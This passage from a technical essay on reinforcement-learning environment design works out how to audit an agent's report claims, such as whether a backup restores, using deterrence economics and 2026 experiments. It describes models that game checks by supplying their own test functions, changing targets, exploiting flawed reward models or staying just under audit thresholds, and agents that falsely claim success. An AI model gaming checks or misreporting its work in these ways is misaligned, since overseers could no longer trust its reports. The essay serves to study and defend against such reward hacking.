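on average. Lying stops paying once this is no more than h, which happens when

q ≥ (g − h) / (g + F)

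The formula assumes that the environment withdraws the credit as well as imposing the fine. A survey of the economics of crime published by FindLaw likewise assumes that offenders lose their gain as well as being punished, but notes that in some models they keep part of it. If the environment imposed the fine but left the agent its credit, the threshold would be (g − h) / F, which is twice the original threshold when g and F are both 1.

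A check that misses a share m of false claims catches a lie with probability q(1 − m) instead of q, so the threshold has to be divided by 1 − m. With g = 1 and h = 0.2, the results are:

| Fine | Audit probability, perfect check | Audit probability, check that misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | Impossible |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

If there is no penalty for lying and the check misses 30% of lies, lying earns an average reward of 0.3, more than the 0.2 for honesty, even when the environment checks every claim.

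Running a $2 restore test on a random 16% of backups would cost about $328,000 over 1,024,000 rollouts, compared with $2.05 million for testing every backup. If the test misses 30% of broken backups, about 23% of backups must be tested to catch the same share of broken ones, which raises the cost to about $468,000.

The audits are valuable because they make lying a bad choice on every rollout, including the 84% that nobody checks. The number of lies they catch can't justify this saving. If 30% of the backup claims are false and the agent doesn't change its behaviour, auditing 16% of claims catches about 49,000 false ones, while about 258,000 still receive credit. Once the agent has stopped lying, further audits catch nothing, and the money for them could be spent elsewhere.

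Auditing a type of claim below its threshold rate catches some lies but still leaves the agent with a reason to lie. At an audit rate of 0.08, half the threshold, a false claim still earns 0.6 on average. The designer has to pay for enough audits to reach the threshold, raise the penalty for lying, or stop rewarding that type of claim. At the threshold of 0.16, lying and admitting earn the same, so the audit rate should be somewhat higher. At 0.2, a lie earns zero on average, and the restore tests cost about $410,000.

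Restore tests and service searches at 16% now cost about $655,000 together, which leaves more than $800,000 of the $1.5 million budget. With fixed false-claim rates, the same budget paid for only some of the restore tests and no searches.

The formula covers an agent that knows its claim is false. An agent that made a backup but never tested it may think that it probably works. If t is the chance that the claim is true, asserting it stops paying when

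q ≥ (g − h) / ((1 − t)(g + F))

With a fine of 4, deterring an agent that is 50% sure the backup works from claiming that it does takes an audit probability of 0.32. If the agent is 70% sure, it takes 0.53. An agent that is 90% sure will make the claim even if the environment checks every time, unless the fine is at least 7. A designer therefore has to decide how sure the agent should be before making the claim. Requiring it to be more than 50% sure doubles the cost of the restore tests to about $655,000.

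A larger reward for honest admissions also lowers the required audit probability. Raising h from 0.2 to 0.6 halves that probability whatever the fine, but it also halves what the agent gains by making a backup that works. If the task required a backup, the reward for saying nothing about it must also be less than h, or the agent won't mention it.

All of this assumes that the agent acts to maximise its average reward. Whether trained models respond as the formula predicts has to be tested separately.

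### What economists proved about auditing

The deterrence formula is a simple case of a problem that economists have studied since the 1960s. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of the same time and resources. It defines society's loss as the sum of the harm from offences and the costs of catching and punishing offenders.

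Becker showed that if offenders care only about average outcomes, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the number of offences unchanged but reduces spending on police and courts. The total loss is then smallest when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is very large. If offenders enjoy risk, the best policy keeps both at moderate levels. Becker thought the second case was the realistic one, because studies of major crimes suggested that offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment.

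He also pointed out that a fine costs society almost nothing, since someone else receives the money, whereas prison harms the offender and also costs the public money. A penalty in a reward program likewise uses almost no resources, which makes large penalties tempting.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this approach to tax evasion in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer chooses how much income to hide, not just whether to hide any. They proved that the taxpayer declares more income when audits are more frequent or penalties are higher, and hides some whenever the expected penalty on a hidden dollar is less than the tax on it. Similarly, an agent writing a report with many claims can choose how much to exaggerate.

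Robert Townsend's 1979 work on costly state verification addresses which reports to audit, a question these models leave open. It considers a borrower whose income the lender can see only by paying for an inspection. Townsend showed that if each type of report is either always or never inspected, the best contract resembles ordinary debt. The borrower either pays a fixed sum and isn't inspected, or reports being unable to pay and is inspected. The lender pays to inspect only the reports that would benefit a dishonest borrower. For the migration agent, those are claims of success. An admission that the backup is broken needs little checking, because an agent with a working backup would lose reward by making it.

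Townsend also noted that random inspections could work better than guaranteed ones. In 1987, Kim Border and Joel Sobel analyzed random audits by an authority that collects payments from people whose wealth it can't see. In the best schemes, people who report more wealth pay more and face fewer audits, and people found honest in an audit receive a rebate. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that audits should also be random when the person reporting dislikes risk, and that someone found truthful should receive a reward. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites the 1989 result and applies the economics of law enforcement to AI agents that solve tasks and agents that audit them.

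A bonus for verified claims can replace much of the fine for failing an audit. Suppose the audit probability stays at 0.16, an unchecked backup claim earns 0.4 points, and a claim that passes an audit earns 4.15. A true claim still earns about 1 point on average, but a fine of 0.85 is enough to deter lying, instead of 4. Deterrence depends on the difference between passing and failing an audit, which is 5 points in both schemes. The bonus therefore lowers the fine but doesn't reduce what an honest agent loses when an audit wrongly rejects a true claim.

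Random audits also have to remain secret until the agent can no longer change its behaviour. According to *Blindfold* (2026), a paper on hiding audit decisions from agents, Joshua Gans and Richard Holden proved that year that randomised oversight deters a reward-maximising agent only if the agent can't learn whether it will be audited before it acts. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* likewise treats predictable audits as equivalent to none. A training environment can decide whether to audit a report after the agent has submitted it, but that doesn't help if the decisions follow a pattern, such as always auditing the same tasks, because the agent could learn the pattern over many rollouts.

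### Why not sample rarely and fine heavily?

Becker's result suggests an even cheaper design. With a fine of 79, the required audit probability is 1%, and the restore tests cost about $20,500. A fine of 799 reduces the cost to about $2,000, and the formula puts no upper limit on the fine. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar problem when someone pays an agent for work and inspects the work at random. The payer may have no best policy, because they can always inspect a little less often and scale up the payments.

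The difficulty is that real checks sometimes reject true claims. If a share a of true claims fail the audit, an honest agent loses an average of

q × a × (g + F)

Suppose every backup works, but 5% of restore tests fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the backup. These are the results for three designs with equal deterrence:

| Audit probability | Fine | Audits over the run | Honest claims wrongly fined | Loss for each |
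|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4 | 163,840 | 8,192 | 5 |
| 1% | 79 | 10,240 | 512 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 799 | 1,024 | about 51 | 800 |

False alarms cause an average loss of 0.04 per claim in each case, so they don't make rare audits worse on average. But rarer audits concentrate that loss on fewer rollouts. In the last design, a false alarm occurs about once in 20 training steps, and one honest rollout then receives −799 while the other 1,023 in the step receive 1 each. Because the penalty is so large, training strongly discourages whatever the model did in that rollout, although it did nothing wrong.

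Raising the fine without lowering the audit rate does increase the average loss. With an audit probability of 16% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a fine above 99 makes a true claim worth less than an admission of failure. The agent would then do best by making a working backup and reporting that the backup doesn't work.

As penalties make false claims rarer, true claims rejected by mistake make up a larger share of all rejections. Late in training, the penalties therefore fall mostly on honest claims.

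Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested rare audits with severe fines. They trained small language models against a flawed reward model and audited some outputs with a more reliable one, using a design based on Allingham and Sandmo. They kept the audit probability multiplied by the fine rate constant. When they audited 20% of outputs with mild fines, judges preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained baseline's 71.4% of the time. With audits of 2% and severe fines, the figure was 67.2%, barely above the 66.6% with no audits. They attribute part of the gap to a few heavily fined samples dominating the training updates. The result suggests that equal expected fines can have different effects, but the experiment measured the general quality of answers, so it doesn't show that reports would respond the same way.

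Retesting rejected claims before imposing any fine is a better use of money than increasing the fine. In the 16% design with all backups working, retesting the 8,192 rejected claims would cost about $16,000, or 5% of the audit budget. If the two tests fail independently, the false-alarm rate drops from 5% to 0.25%. The second test should run on a different system, because a spare server with too little memory could cause the same false alarm twice.

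### Sorting the eight migration claims

Given these results, the environment should check a claim every time if a reliable check costs little. If a reliable check costs too much to run every time, the environment should check only a sample of such claims. If no reliable check is affordable at the required audit rate, the claim should earn no reward.

Rewarding a claim without ever checking it isn't one of the options here, because the agent would learn to make the claim whether or not it was true. That option made sense for small harms when the rate of false claims was fixed.

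| Claim | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the script | Check always | A log lookup costs $102 for the whole run |
| Edited only the migrations folder | Check always | Comparing fingerprints costs $427 |
| The new column exists | Check always | A ready-made query costs $6 |
| All tests pass | Check always | Rerunning the suite costs about $3,000 |
| The missing index caused the slowdown | Check always, but credit only the measured effect | Timed trials cost about $13,700 and show whether the index speeds up lookups |
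| The backup can be restored | Sample | A $2 test is reliable but costs $2.05 million if it runs every time |
| No other service uses the old column | Sample | A $2 search is reliable if the list of services is complete |
| The design is easy to maintain | Leave unrewarded | Review costs $20 and experts may disagree |

Sampling the five cheapest checks at 16% would save about $14,500 over the run, which isn't worth the loss of information. Running them every time also removes the need for a fine, because a caught lie earns zero, less than the 0.2 for an admission. Without a fine, an honest agent loses only its credit when a check raises a false alarm. Leaving out the fine works as long as the check misses less than 20% of false claims. Above that, the environment needs a fine or a better check.

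Timed trials can easily test whether the index makes lookups faster, but they can't confirm what caused the original slowdown. If the environment credited the full causal claim whenever the trials succeeded, the agent would learn to present any improvement as a fix for the original cause. The environment should reward only the claim that lookups are faster with the index.

The two sampled claims are sampled only because each check costs $2. A designer could afford to check the search claim every time if each task used one shared search, and the restore claim every time if the tests used a 10-gigabyte database. A designer worried about failures that appear only in large databases could restore a small one every time and a full-size one on a random sample.

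Sampling doesn't make it practical to check the claim about the design. At an audit rate of 16%, expert reviews would cost about $3.3 million and take nearly 33,000 hours. Cutting the rate to 1% would reduce the cost to about $205,000 but require a fine of 79 for a judgement on which competent reviewers might differ. If reviewers rejected 20% of the designs the agent had fairly described as maintainable, about 2,000 honest reports would receive that fine.

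When a claim is left unrewarded, the agent's reward is the same whether or not the claim appears in its report. The agent can therefore include a warning that nobody can easily confirm, such as "I suspect that the migration dropped some rows", without losing reward. Admitting that an unrewarded claim hasn't been established must also earn no reward, or the agent could increase its reward by listing things it hasn't established.

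Claims that are meant to go unrewarded must earn no credit from any part of the reward program. If a judge model also scores the report for being helpful or convincing, a claim such as "the design is easy to maintain" may raise that score. The designer can prevent this by removing unrewarded claims before the judge reads the report.

Leaving such claims unrewarded gives the agent no incentive to make them carefully. An instruction can partly make up for this. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes experiments in which language models could cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests while ignoring the specification. A stated threat of review deterred one model, while a plain statement of the rule worked for all of them. Adding a sentence to the task that tells the agent to label opinions and untested statements takes very little effort, but an instruction that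 works before training may stop working if other rewards favor ignoring it.

This plan checks the five cheap claims every time and samples the two $2 claims at 16%. It costs about $673,000, less than 3% of the cost of checking everything. The sampling rate would need to be higher if the checks miss false claims or if the designer wants the agent to be more than barely confident before it makes a claim.

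## Running sampled checks during reinforcement learning

In the plan for the migration run, the environment audits 16% of the claims about the backup and gives −4 points for each false one it catches. At that rate, a false claim scores no higher on average than an admission. However, the training algorithm works from comparisons between a few attempts at the same task, not from that average. It makes the better-scoring attempts more likely, so an audit can change the model only by changing how the attempts in a group compare.

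### From a group of attempts to an update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm of this kind. For each prompt, the model makes K attempts, and attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. GRPO turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation of those rewards, which measures how widely they are spread. Some versions don't divide by σ, which gives centred advantages instead of normalised ones. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

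Suppose the backup is broken in all 16 attempts at a migration task. The agent falsely claims that it works in four reports and admits that it doesn't in the other 12. Without audits, each false claim scores 1 point and each admission 0.2, so the average is 0.4. The centred advantages are +0.6 for a false claim and −0.2 for an admission, so the update makes lying more likely. If the environment audits one of the four false claims, the average drops to about 0.09. The caught claim has an advantage of −4.09, but the advantage of each uncaught claim rises to +0.91 because the average has fallen.

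At a 16% audit rate, a false claim's centred advantage averages zero over all possible selections of attempts to audit, as the deterrence formula implies. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove more generally that with centred advantages, the average update depends only on each attempt's chance of an audit and on the reward for a caught falsehood. Auditing whole groups instead of scattered attempts changes only the noise around that average.

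The noise can be large. When 16% of claims are audited, about half of the groups with four false claims have none of those four audited. Training on these groups reinforces lying, while training on the other half discourages it.

### Why the training record can't replace audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that watching the training record for signs of lying, such as an unusual pattern in the rewards, can't work in general. It therefore can't replace audits, though it would be cheaper. Two training runs could use the same model, prompts, random choices and cheap check, with every accepted answer correct in one run and some wrong in the other. Only the cheap check sets the reward, so both runs produce the same rewards, updates and record. A monitor that uses only this record must give the same result for both runs, so it either raises a false alarm in the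 first or misses the errors in the second.

For the same reason, no adjustment to training that uses only this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct answers. If the correct answers and the errors were swapped, the record would be the same, and the adjustment would then suppress the correct answers.

Moya and colleagues limit this result to methods that use no other information about the task. A log lookup uses other information, so the result doesn't apply to the claim to have run a script. It applies in full to the backup claim, which can't be checked in the log.

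They also show how badly training can go without audits. A half-billion-parameter model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the check covered only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint passed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

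The initial error rate can strongly affect whether correctness improves during training. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the initial share of errors among accepted answers. At 10%, correctness improved throughout. At 30%, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start. It therefore makes sense to measure how often a type of claim is false before rewarding it.

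The remedy uses audits to estimate which change to the model would make accepted errors more likely. It removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, then updates the model in the direction opposite to what remains. On the digit task, the share of correct answers reached 97.2% when the environment audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

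That success may not carry over to larger models. When Li and colleagues tried the method on a 3-billion-parameter model, the original version ruined the model within one step. Their adapted version kept the model working, but 64.8% of the model's attempts late in training exploited the cheap check. The method leaves the reward for a caught error unchanged, so ordinary training keeps reinforcing the error while the correction discourages it. This was one run of an adaptation that lacks the original's guarantees, but methods that lowered the reward for caught errors did much better in the same setting.

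### What a caught falsehood should earn

Li and colleagues tested such methods in two environments. In one, a 4-billion-parameter model solves programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice website. It can pass by supplying its own test function, which the grader runs. In the other, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model combines given numbers to reach a target, and it can pass by changing the target in its own solution file. A hack is an attempt that passes the weaker check but fails a stronger one. Every run in the main comparisons lasted 40 steps and started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its attempts.

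Let a be the reward for a pass and b the reward for an ordinary failure. Suppose a caught hack also gets b, since the attempt did fail, and a group of 16 attempts contains four hacks and 12 ordinary failures. Without an audit, each hack has a normalised advantage of +1.68. If the environment audits all four hacks and gives them b, all 16 attempts have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, even though the designer has paid for four audits.

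Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack 2b − a, which is as far below b as a is above it. In the same group, each hack's advantage becomes −1.68, and each failure's changes from −0.56 to +0.56. This made a large difference in the LeetCode environment:

| Passing attempts that the environment audits | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 53.4% |
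| All those in eight random groups per step | b | 42.5% |
| All those in the eight groups with the fewest passes | b | 46.4% |
| All those in the eight groups with the fewest passes | 2b − a | 0.04% |
| Every one (three runs) | b | 1.4% to 21.1% |
| Every one (three runs) | 2b − a | 0% |

The first four rows come from single runs, but the last two are consistent with them. Even when the environment caught every hack, some hacking continued unless a caught hack received a lower reward than an ordinary failure.

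One reason is that a model can solve a problem correctly and still supply its own test function. The stronger check passes that attempt, and the reward reinforces the habit, which becomes a hack when the model reaches a problem it can't solve. With full audits and a reward of b, as many as 43% of late attempts still supplied their own tests, compared with at most 0.12% with a reward of 2b − a. An agent that always claims its backup works without testing it has a similar habit. Whenever the backup happens to work, an audit confirms the claim and the agent gets rewarded for making it.

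In the migration plan, a caught falsehood earns 0 on the claims that the environment checks every time, and an admission earns 0.2. With centred advantages, catching all four false claims in the earlier group changes each one's advantage from +0.6 to −0.15, so training discourages them a quarter as strongly as it would have encouraged them uncaught. With normalised advantages, the two effects are equally strong. If admissions also earned 0, a group of only caught falsehoods and admissions would provide no training signal because all the rewards would be equal.

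### Starting with the groups that pass least

An unaudited hack gains more from some groups than from others. If k of the K attempts in a group pass and all of them are hacks, each has a normalised advantage of

√( (K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk) )

For a group of 16, this gives:

| Passing attempts in the group | Advantage of each unaudited hack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
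| 16 | 0 |

A hack that passes is strongly reinforced when the rest of its group fails, and not reinforced at all when the whole group passes. Li and colleagues therefore audit whole groups in order of their number of passes, starting with the fewest, until the audit budget runs out. If three groups have 2, 4 and 14 passes, a budget of 30% of passes allows six audits, enough to cover the first two groups completely. They prove that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks among comparable designs, as long as an audit is worth no more in a group with many passes than in one with few.

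In the LeetCode environment, with a budget of a third of passing attempts, auditing in this order removed nearly all hacking within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing whole groups in random order, with the same penalty and budget rule, left hacks in 36% to 52% of late attempts. Auditing single attempts at random left hacks in 46% to 56%, about as many as with no audits. The ordered audits also used about half as many checks, because the budget was a share of passing attempts, and fewer attempts passed as hacking stopped.

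The results held on new problems, where the models trained with ordered audits hacked in at most 0.3% of their answers and those trained with randomly ordered audits hacked in 49% to 62%.

This order leaves groups with many passes unaudited, and hacking spread into those groups when a caught hack earned only b. The share of hacks in groups where at least 12 of 16 attempts passed rose from about half to over 80%, and audits of groups with few passes then found no more hacks than random audits would have. With the stronger penalty, hacking collapsed before it could spread.

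Starting audits early helps for the same reason. At a budget of 20%, ordered audits removed hacking in two runs where auditing began after 80 steps of training. In a pilot where auditing began after 120 steps, the same budget left hacks in 31% of late attempts.

### Why a bigger fine can't replace audits

Normalised advantages have a lower limit. Li and colleagues prove that no attempt's advantage can fall below

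−(K − 1) / √K

which is −3.75 for a group of 16 and about −2.47 for a group of eight. A huge fine pulls one reward far below the others, but it also increases σ, the number that GRPO divides by. Beyond a certain point, the fine and σ grow together and their ratio stays the same.

Suppose one report in a group of 16 falsely claims a working backup and the other 15 admit the problem. The false claim's advantage is +3.75 if nobody audits it and −3.75 if an audit catches it, whether the fine is 4 or 799. At audit probability q, the average advantage is 3.75 × (1 − 2q), which is positive unless the environment audits at least half of such claims. At 16%, the average is still +2.55, although that audit rate is high enough to deter lying according to the deterrence formula. With four false claims and 12 admissions, the false claims also have a positive average advantage at 16%, however large the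 fine.

The effect reverses in a group where almost every claim is true. If 15 backups work and one doesn't, a false claim about the failed one has an advantage of zero if it isn't audited, because it earns the same reward as the others, and −3.75 if it is caught. Even rare audits discourage lying in such a group. Normalisation therefore weakens random audits on tasks where most attempts admit failure, which are also the tasks where a lie stands out most.

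In the LeetCode runs, a larger penalty made up for rare audits only temporarily. At a budget of 10%, ordered audits with a penalty of −2.5 left hacks in 40% and 45% of late attempts. Raising the penalty to −11.5 cut hacking to 2% about halfway through training, but hacking rose to 10% by the end and to 45% within ten steps of a continued run. Doubling the budget to 20% and keeping the penalty at −2.5 worked in both runs.

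Li and colleagues also strengthened the correction without more audits. They calculated the audited groups' normalised advantages with and without the audit, then multiplied the difference by 3.1. The limit doesn't restrict this multiplication, because it happens after the division by σ. In one run at a budget of 10%, this method reduced hacking to 0.04%.

### Reweighting by the audit probability

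Statisticians often correct for a partial sample by giving each sampled item more weight when its chance of selection was lower. This is inverse-propensity weighting. Applied to audits, it sets the reward for a caught falsehood at

a + (c − a) / q

where a is the usual reward for the claim and c is the average reward that the designer wants a false claim to have. With probability 1 − q nobody audits the claim and it earns a, so the average works out to exactly c.

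The migration plan already does this, with a = 1, q = 0.16 and c = 0.2, which gives the caught reward of −4. The deterrence formula is the same equation solved for q instead of the penalty.

Li and colleagues tested this reweighting in Countdown-Code, auditing a random 28% of passing attempts and using centred advantages. When they set c equal to the reward for an ordinary failure, so that hacking broke even, 14.7% of attempts late in training were still hacks. When they set c at 2b − a, well below break-even, hacks fell below 1% in all three runs. Adding normalisation, which divides advantages by σ, raised hacks to 19% because the limit on advantages cancelled most of the larger penalty. The break-even and normalised results each come from a single run, but they suggest that designers should set c well below break-even and leave out normalisation.

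The models from the successful runs, which were trained with reweighting, scored 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points lower on new problems than models trained with ordered audits and about the same number of checks. Part of the gap came from answers that reached the length limit, but among complete answers it was still 4.5 to 5.9 points.

A related method corrects the advantages instead of the rewards. Nazmus Sakib, Sadif Ahmed and Nafiu Rahman proposed it in an October 2026 blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*, which Li and colleagues describe. For each audited group, the method calculates the normalised advantages before and after the audit and divides the change by the group's audit probability. On average, this gives the same update as auditing everything, and the limit on advantages doesn't interfere. Sakib and colleagues measured the noise in these estimates on recorded coding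 attempts, without training a model.

When Li and colleagues trained with the method in Countdown-Code, hacks fell to between 0.4% and 2.2% of late attempts, but accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with ordered audits. In the LeetCode environment they detected no difference in accuracy, though accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread.

The researchers then audited every passing attempt in Countdown-Code, which gives the same average update without sampling noise. In all three runs, accuracy came within about two points of that reached with ordered audits, which used only 28% as many checks. So the average update was sound, and the lost accuracy came from the randomness of the audits and how they were spread across groups. Giving groups with few passes a higher audit probability recovered 6.8 points in one run. But to choose those probabilities,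 the researchers first checked 5,250 attempts outside training, 3.5 times the 1,498 they checked during it.

In their post, Sakib and colleagues recommended favouring groups with more passes, because this makes the estimate of the full audit less noisy. Li and colleagues favour groups with fewer passes, because training reinforces an uncaught hack most strongly in those groups. The post tested how well sampled audits estimate the full audit on fixed data, so it doesn't contradict the training results.

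### Rare audits with large fines

Wang and colleagues, who compared mild and severe fines, trained with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer with the average of the others in its group. RLOO doesn't divide by σ, so its advantages have no fixed limit, and such a limit can't explain why the rare, severe audits did badly. Without the limit, a single fined answer can dominate an update. The lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 with no audits.

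Their model had 1.7 billion parameters and trained for 600 steps, with 64 prompts per step and eight answers to each. A flawed reward model scored the answers, and the average of two larger reward models served as the audit. An audited answer received

reliable score − F × max(0, excess − tolerance)

The excess is the amount by which the flawed score exceeds the reliable one, and F is the fine for each unit of excess above the tolerance. The tolerance covered 90% of the starting model's answers, so ordinary disagreement between the scores rarely led to a fine. In the main comparison, the audit probability times F was always 1. Two judge models then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts.

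| Audits | Share of answers audited | F | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | Not applicable | 0.666 |
| Random | 2% | 50 | 0.672 |
| Random | 5% | 20 | 0.709 |
| Random | 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| Random, no fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 |
| Targeted | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 |
| Every answer, no fine | 100% | 0 | 0.757 |

Across the three random designs with equal expected fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). Almost all of the increase came between 2% and 5%. This is good evidence that a 2% audit probability was too low in this setting, but much weaker evidence for choosing between 5% and 20%.

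The designs also differed slightly in how strongly they deterred. Above the tolerance, each extra unit of excess brings an average fine of 1 point but earns a point whenever nobody audits the answer, for an average net change of −0.02 points at a 2% audit rate and −0.20 at 20%. Frequent audits therefore made exploiting the flawed model less attractive as well as reducing the noise. Wang and colleagues included the 5% design without a fine to separate deterrence from the benefit of more accurate scores. It raised the win rate by only 0.014, compared with 0.043 with a fine.

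Rare audits had some effect. Without audits, 41% of the gain in the flawed score did not appear in the reliable score. A 2% audit rate with severe penalties cut that share to 20%. But the reliable score had influenced the training, so it isn't an independent measure of how much the exploitation fell.

### Two different results on targeting

The targeted audits in this experiment checked answers that the flawed reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. Wang and colleagues found that random audits worked about as well per audit. For every thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.0028 with random audits at 5% and by 0.0026 with targeted ones.

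However, that comparison depends on the random audit rate. At a 20% rate, each thousand random audits raised the win rate by only about 0.0008. Random auditing at this rate used 2.4 times as many audits as the targeted design but reached a lower win rate. Targeting may therefore help a designer who already has most of the benefit of random audits.

Li and colleagues found a far larger difference between targeted and random audits, but their random audits were too rare for the penalty they used. When a caught hack receives a reward of 2b − a, the deterrence formula always requires an audit probability of 50%. In the LeetCode environment, where a is 3.5 and b is 0.5, the calculation is (3.5 − 0.5) / (3.5 + 2.5) = 0.5. At the 33% they used, a hack still earned more on average than an ordinary failure, 1.52 points compared with 0.5. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty as audits became rarer,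 so exploitation still brought no gain on average. When Li and colleagues did something similar with reweighting and centred advantages, their random audits also suppressed hacking.

Disagreement between reward models suggests which answers are probably bad, while the number of passes in a group shows where an uncaught falsehood would gain the most. An environment could use both targeting rules, though neither group of researchers tested them together.

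Choosing audits by suspicion also gives the model a threshold to stay under. Wang and colleagues looked for a cluster of answers just below the threshold and found 3.7% more than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% under random audits. The interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the cluster could be chance. The share of answers above the threshold rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%, so the model didn't avoid audits overall. That increase also raises the cost of checking when each audit costs $2.

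### Setting up the backup audits

None of these experiments rewarded claims in an agent's report. The models had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, and they exploited code graders, a partial check on digits, or errors in a reward model. Li and colleagues assumed that their stronger check was always right, whereas a restore test can fail on a good backup. The results are useful for choosing between designs, but the exact rates may not transfer to reports from a much larger agent.

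Centred advantages are the safer choice for random audits of the backup claim. The break-even design, which audits 16% of claims with a fine of 4, is probably too weak. Matching the penalty that worked in Countdown-Code would require an average reward of 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6 for a false claim. With a fine of 4, this requires auditing 32% of claims, which costs about $655,000. With a fine of 9, auditing 16% is enough and the cost stays at $328,000, but the agent loses 10 points instead of 5 whenever a working backup fails its restore test, and the updates would be noisier.

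Auditing the groups with the fewest claims first could work with normalised advantages and a smaller penalty. The LeetCode results suggest a budget of at least 20%, or $410,000 if every report makes the claim. The groups have to be ranked by the backup claim alone, since many reports in a group may admit a problem with the backup but agree on everything else. This ranking also puts most of the audits on the hardest tasks. An agent that makes a working backup where the other attempts failed will almost always face a restore test, so false alarms will fall mainly on its best work.

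A report with eight claims raises another problem, which didn't arise in any of the experiments. GRPO usually gives each attempt one advantage, so if an agent migrates the data perfectly but lies about the backup, the penalty makes the whole attempt less likely, including the good migration. This should partly average out over many attempts, but it adds noise, especially when penalties are rare and large.

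A pilot can identify a bad audit design before the full run. Li and colleagues kept the starting model fixed, collected attempts at about 1,000 prompts and applied the stronger check to the attempts that passed. They then calculated the total advantage that hacks would receive under each audit design. They predicted that hacking would persist if this total was positive and stop if it was negative. The prediction was correct in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance.

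For the backup claim, 1,000 groups of 16 would need at most 16,000 restore tests, or $32,000, about a tenth of the cost of auditing at 16%. The same attempts can be used to compare several fines and audit rates. The total's sign is more informative than its size, since one design suppressed hacking less well in training than another despite having a more negative total. The prediction can also go out of date. In the run with the −11.5 penalty, a new calculation at step 40 predicted that hacking would stay below 10%, but it rose to 40.5%.

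## Making expensive claims cheaper to check

Each restore test costs $2, so auditing the backup claim costs between $328,000 and $655,000, depending on the audit rate. A designer who lowers the price of a test can afford to check more often, and several ways to lower it also work for other expensive claims. The simplest is to prepare the answer before training starts.

### Planting the answer

A task designer can give the agent a backup and ask whether it restores, instead of asking the agent to make one. Suppose the designer prepares one backup for each of 1,000 tasks, damages half of the backups, and restores them all to confirm which are good. At $2 per restore, this costs $2,000. Each result becomes the label for all 1,024 attempts at that task, so the environment can check each answer by looking up the label instead of restoring the backup again. OverclaimBench's planted defects work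 the same way.

The tasks need good backups as well as corrupt ones, or an agent could be right every time by calling every backup corrupt. Sanayei and colleagues faced a similar problem when testing checkers. They planted 637 faults of 13 kinds in recorded attempts, including fabricated claims, and paired each faulty version with a clean one. A rival checker, Agent-as-a-Judge, flagged 78% of the faulty versions but also 42% of the clean ones. SAURON flagged 97% of the faulty versions and 2% of the clean ones.

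This method fails when the agent makes the backup itself, because each attempt produces a new file that the designer hasn't labeled. The designer can still avoid some of the checking by planting the fault in the backup tool. If the tool silently skips large tables, any backup of the customer database made with it alone is incomplete, and the designer can check the log to see whether the agent used it. However, a backup made with a working tool can still be bad, since the disk may fill up or the agent may choose the wrong database. Labeling the tool also doesn't cover backups the agent makes with its own export script.

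Planted faults have to vary too. If every corrupt backup is a truncated file, the agent can learn to look only at file sizes and will still miss a lost encryption key.

### Recording more during the run

An investigation takes less work if the environment has already saved what the checker needs. Take the claim that no other service uses the old column. If the environment logs every database query along with the service that sent it, a program can search the log for the column in well under a second. But the log covers only the recorded period, so the search would miss a monthly billing job that didn't run in that time.

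The environment should save its evidence before any checker touches the system. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, describes an evaluator that uses evidence captured before its inspection and keeps a separate record of its own operations. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake a file it created for the agent's work.

The checker also needs an efficient way to search what the environment saved. SAURON, which queries the log and retrieves short extracts, cost about $0.12 per criterion in the main test by Sanayei and colleagues. On a smaller set of criteria, giving the model the whole log tripled the cost and raised F1 by only 0.01. Investigating each criterion separately, instead of grouping those likely to share evidence, raised the cost by 63%. An environment that checks several claims from one report could save money by grouping them in the same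 way.

Saving a copy of the backup lets the environment wait until the agent has submitted its report before deciding whether to test it, though the copy alone doesn't show whether the backup restores. A $2 restore covers a 720-gigabyte backup. At that size, keeping every backup for the whole run would require about 737 petabytes of storage, while deleting the files after each step's audits would reduce that to about 737 terabytes at a time.

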